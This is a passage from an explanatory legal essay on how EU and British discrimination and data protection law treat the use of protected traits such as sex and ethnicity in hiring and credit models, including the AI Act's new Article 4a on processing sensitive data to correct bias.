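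At the sales company with biased managers, a low-rated man could complain that a woman with an identical file got a job because she was a woman. The company's best reply would be that the two were not in comparable situations, because his rating contained information and hers did not. This argument is reasonable, but it might fail. In *Test-Achats*, insurers could also say that men and women presented different risks, and the Court still treated them as comparable.

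### Sensitive data under the AI Act

An organisation needs data on people's protected characteristics to detect a disparity and correct it. Data on sex and age are fairly easy to obtain, but EU data protection law generally forbids processing "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin and sexual orientation. The Eindhoven researchers found that some Dutch organisations had experimented with postcodes as a rough substitute for migration background.

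Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, made an exception for companies that develop "high-risk" systems, a class that includes many hiring and credit tools. They could process sensitive data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since deleted that paragraph and replaced it with a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and those that develop or use other AI systems. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the final agreement restored the "strict necessity" standard. The organisation must meet all of these conditions:

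- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- It limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
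- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

An employer that collected ethnicity data to fix a recruitment model could not then use it for marketing, to take an example from *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024). Organisations can already use the permission in Article 4a, but the Act's duties for high-risk hiring and credit systems, including the duty to examine data for bias, apply only from 2 December 2027, as DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Article 4a does not require the organisations it newly covers to look for bias.

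Article 4a clearly covers measuring results by group (use 1), and its word "correction" probably covers training with the trait (use 4). The article does not settle whether a model may receive an applicant's ethnicity when it decides. Such a model would need sensitive data about every new applicant for as long as it was in use, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data after correcting the bias. Article 4a also lifts only a ban in data protection law, so the ban on direct discrimination still applies.

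The deletion rule conflicts with Kleinberg and colleagues' view that companies should keep their training data so that outsiders can test for bias. If a company has deleted its applicants' ethnicity data, a rejected applicant's expert may be unable to repeat the company's bias test.

British law distinguishes more explicitly between measuring equality and making decisions about individuals. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality, but not to make decisions about a particular person.

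### Whether the separation makes a third category unnecessary

| Use of the trait | Probable position in EU and British law |
|---|---|
| 1. Measuring results by group | Lawful if the organisation may process the data |
| 2. Choosing the target or data | Lawful, and sometimes necessary to avoid indirect discrimination |
| 3. Choosing between models | Lawful, and sometimes necessary for the same reason |
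| 4. Training only | Probably lawful if the finished model contains no exact proxy |
| 5. Input when deciding | Direct discrimination against anyone it disadvantages, unless an exception applies |
| 6. Separate cut-offs | The same, with a narrow opening for tie-breaks in hiring |

Most of what Kleinberg and colleagues hoped for would fit into the first four rows without a category called disparate benefit. American designers run into legal trouble with uses 2 to 4 largely because a court may ask whether they acted "because of" the effect on a group. European courts look mainly at how the finished rule treats people, and they expect organisations to avoid unjustified effects. Motive can still matter, since an employer who picked a neutral criterion to exclude a group would be discriminating directly. The Dutch institute warns that use 4, training a model under a fairness constraint, is often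 ineffective and can make discrimination worse, because it usually doesn't address the cause of the disparity.

The separation works less well when the trait itself is informative at the moment of decision, as in diabetes screening. Doctors in England already estimate the risk of heart disease with QRISK3, a score that takes ethnicity as an input. The provision on different needs in section 158 is a plausible legal basis for this use.

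An employer has no equivalent, so the sales company could not give its model each person's sex. To stop the biased ratings from holding women back, it would have to discard the ratings or collect better ones. Discarding them would give women as many places as a model that used sex would, but the company would lose sales. A third category would therefore help the company there more than it would help the women.
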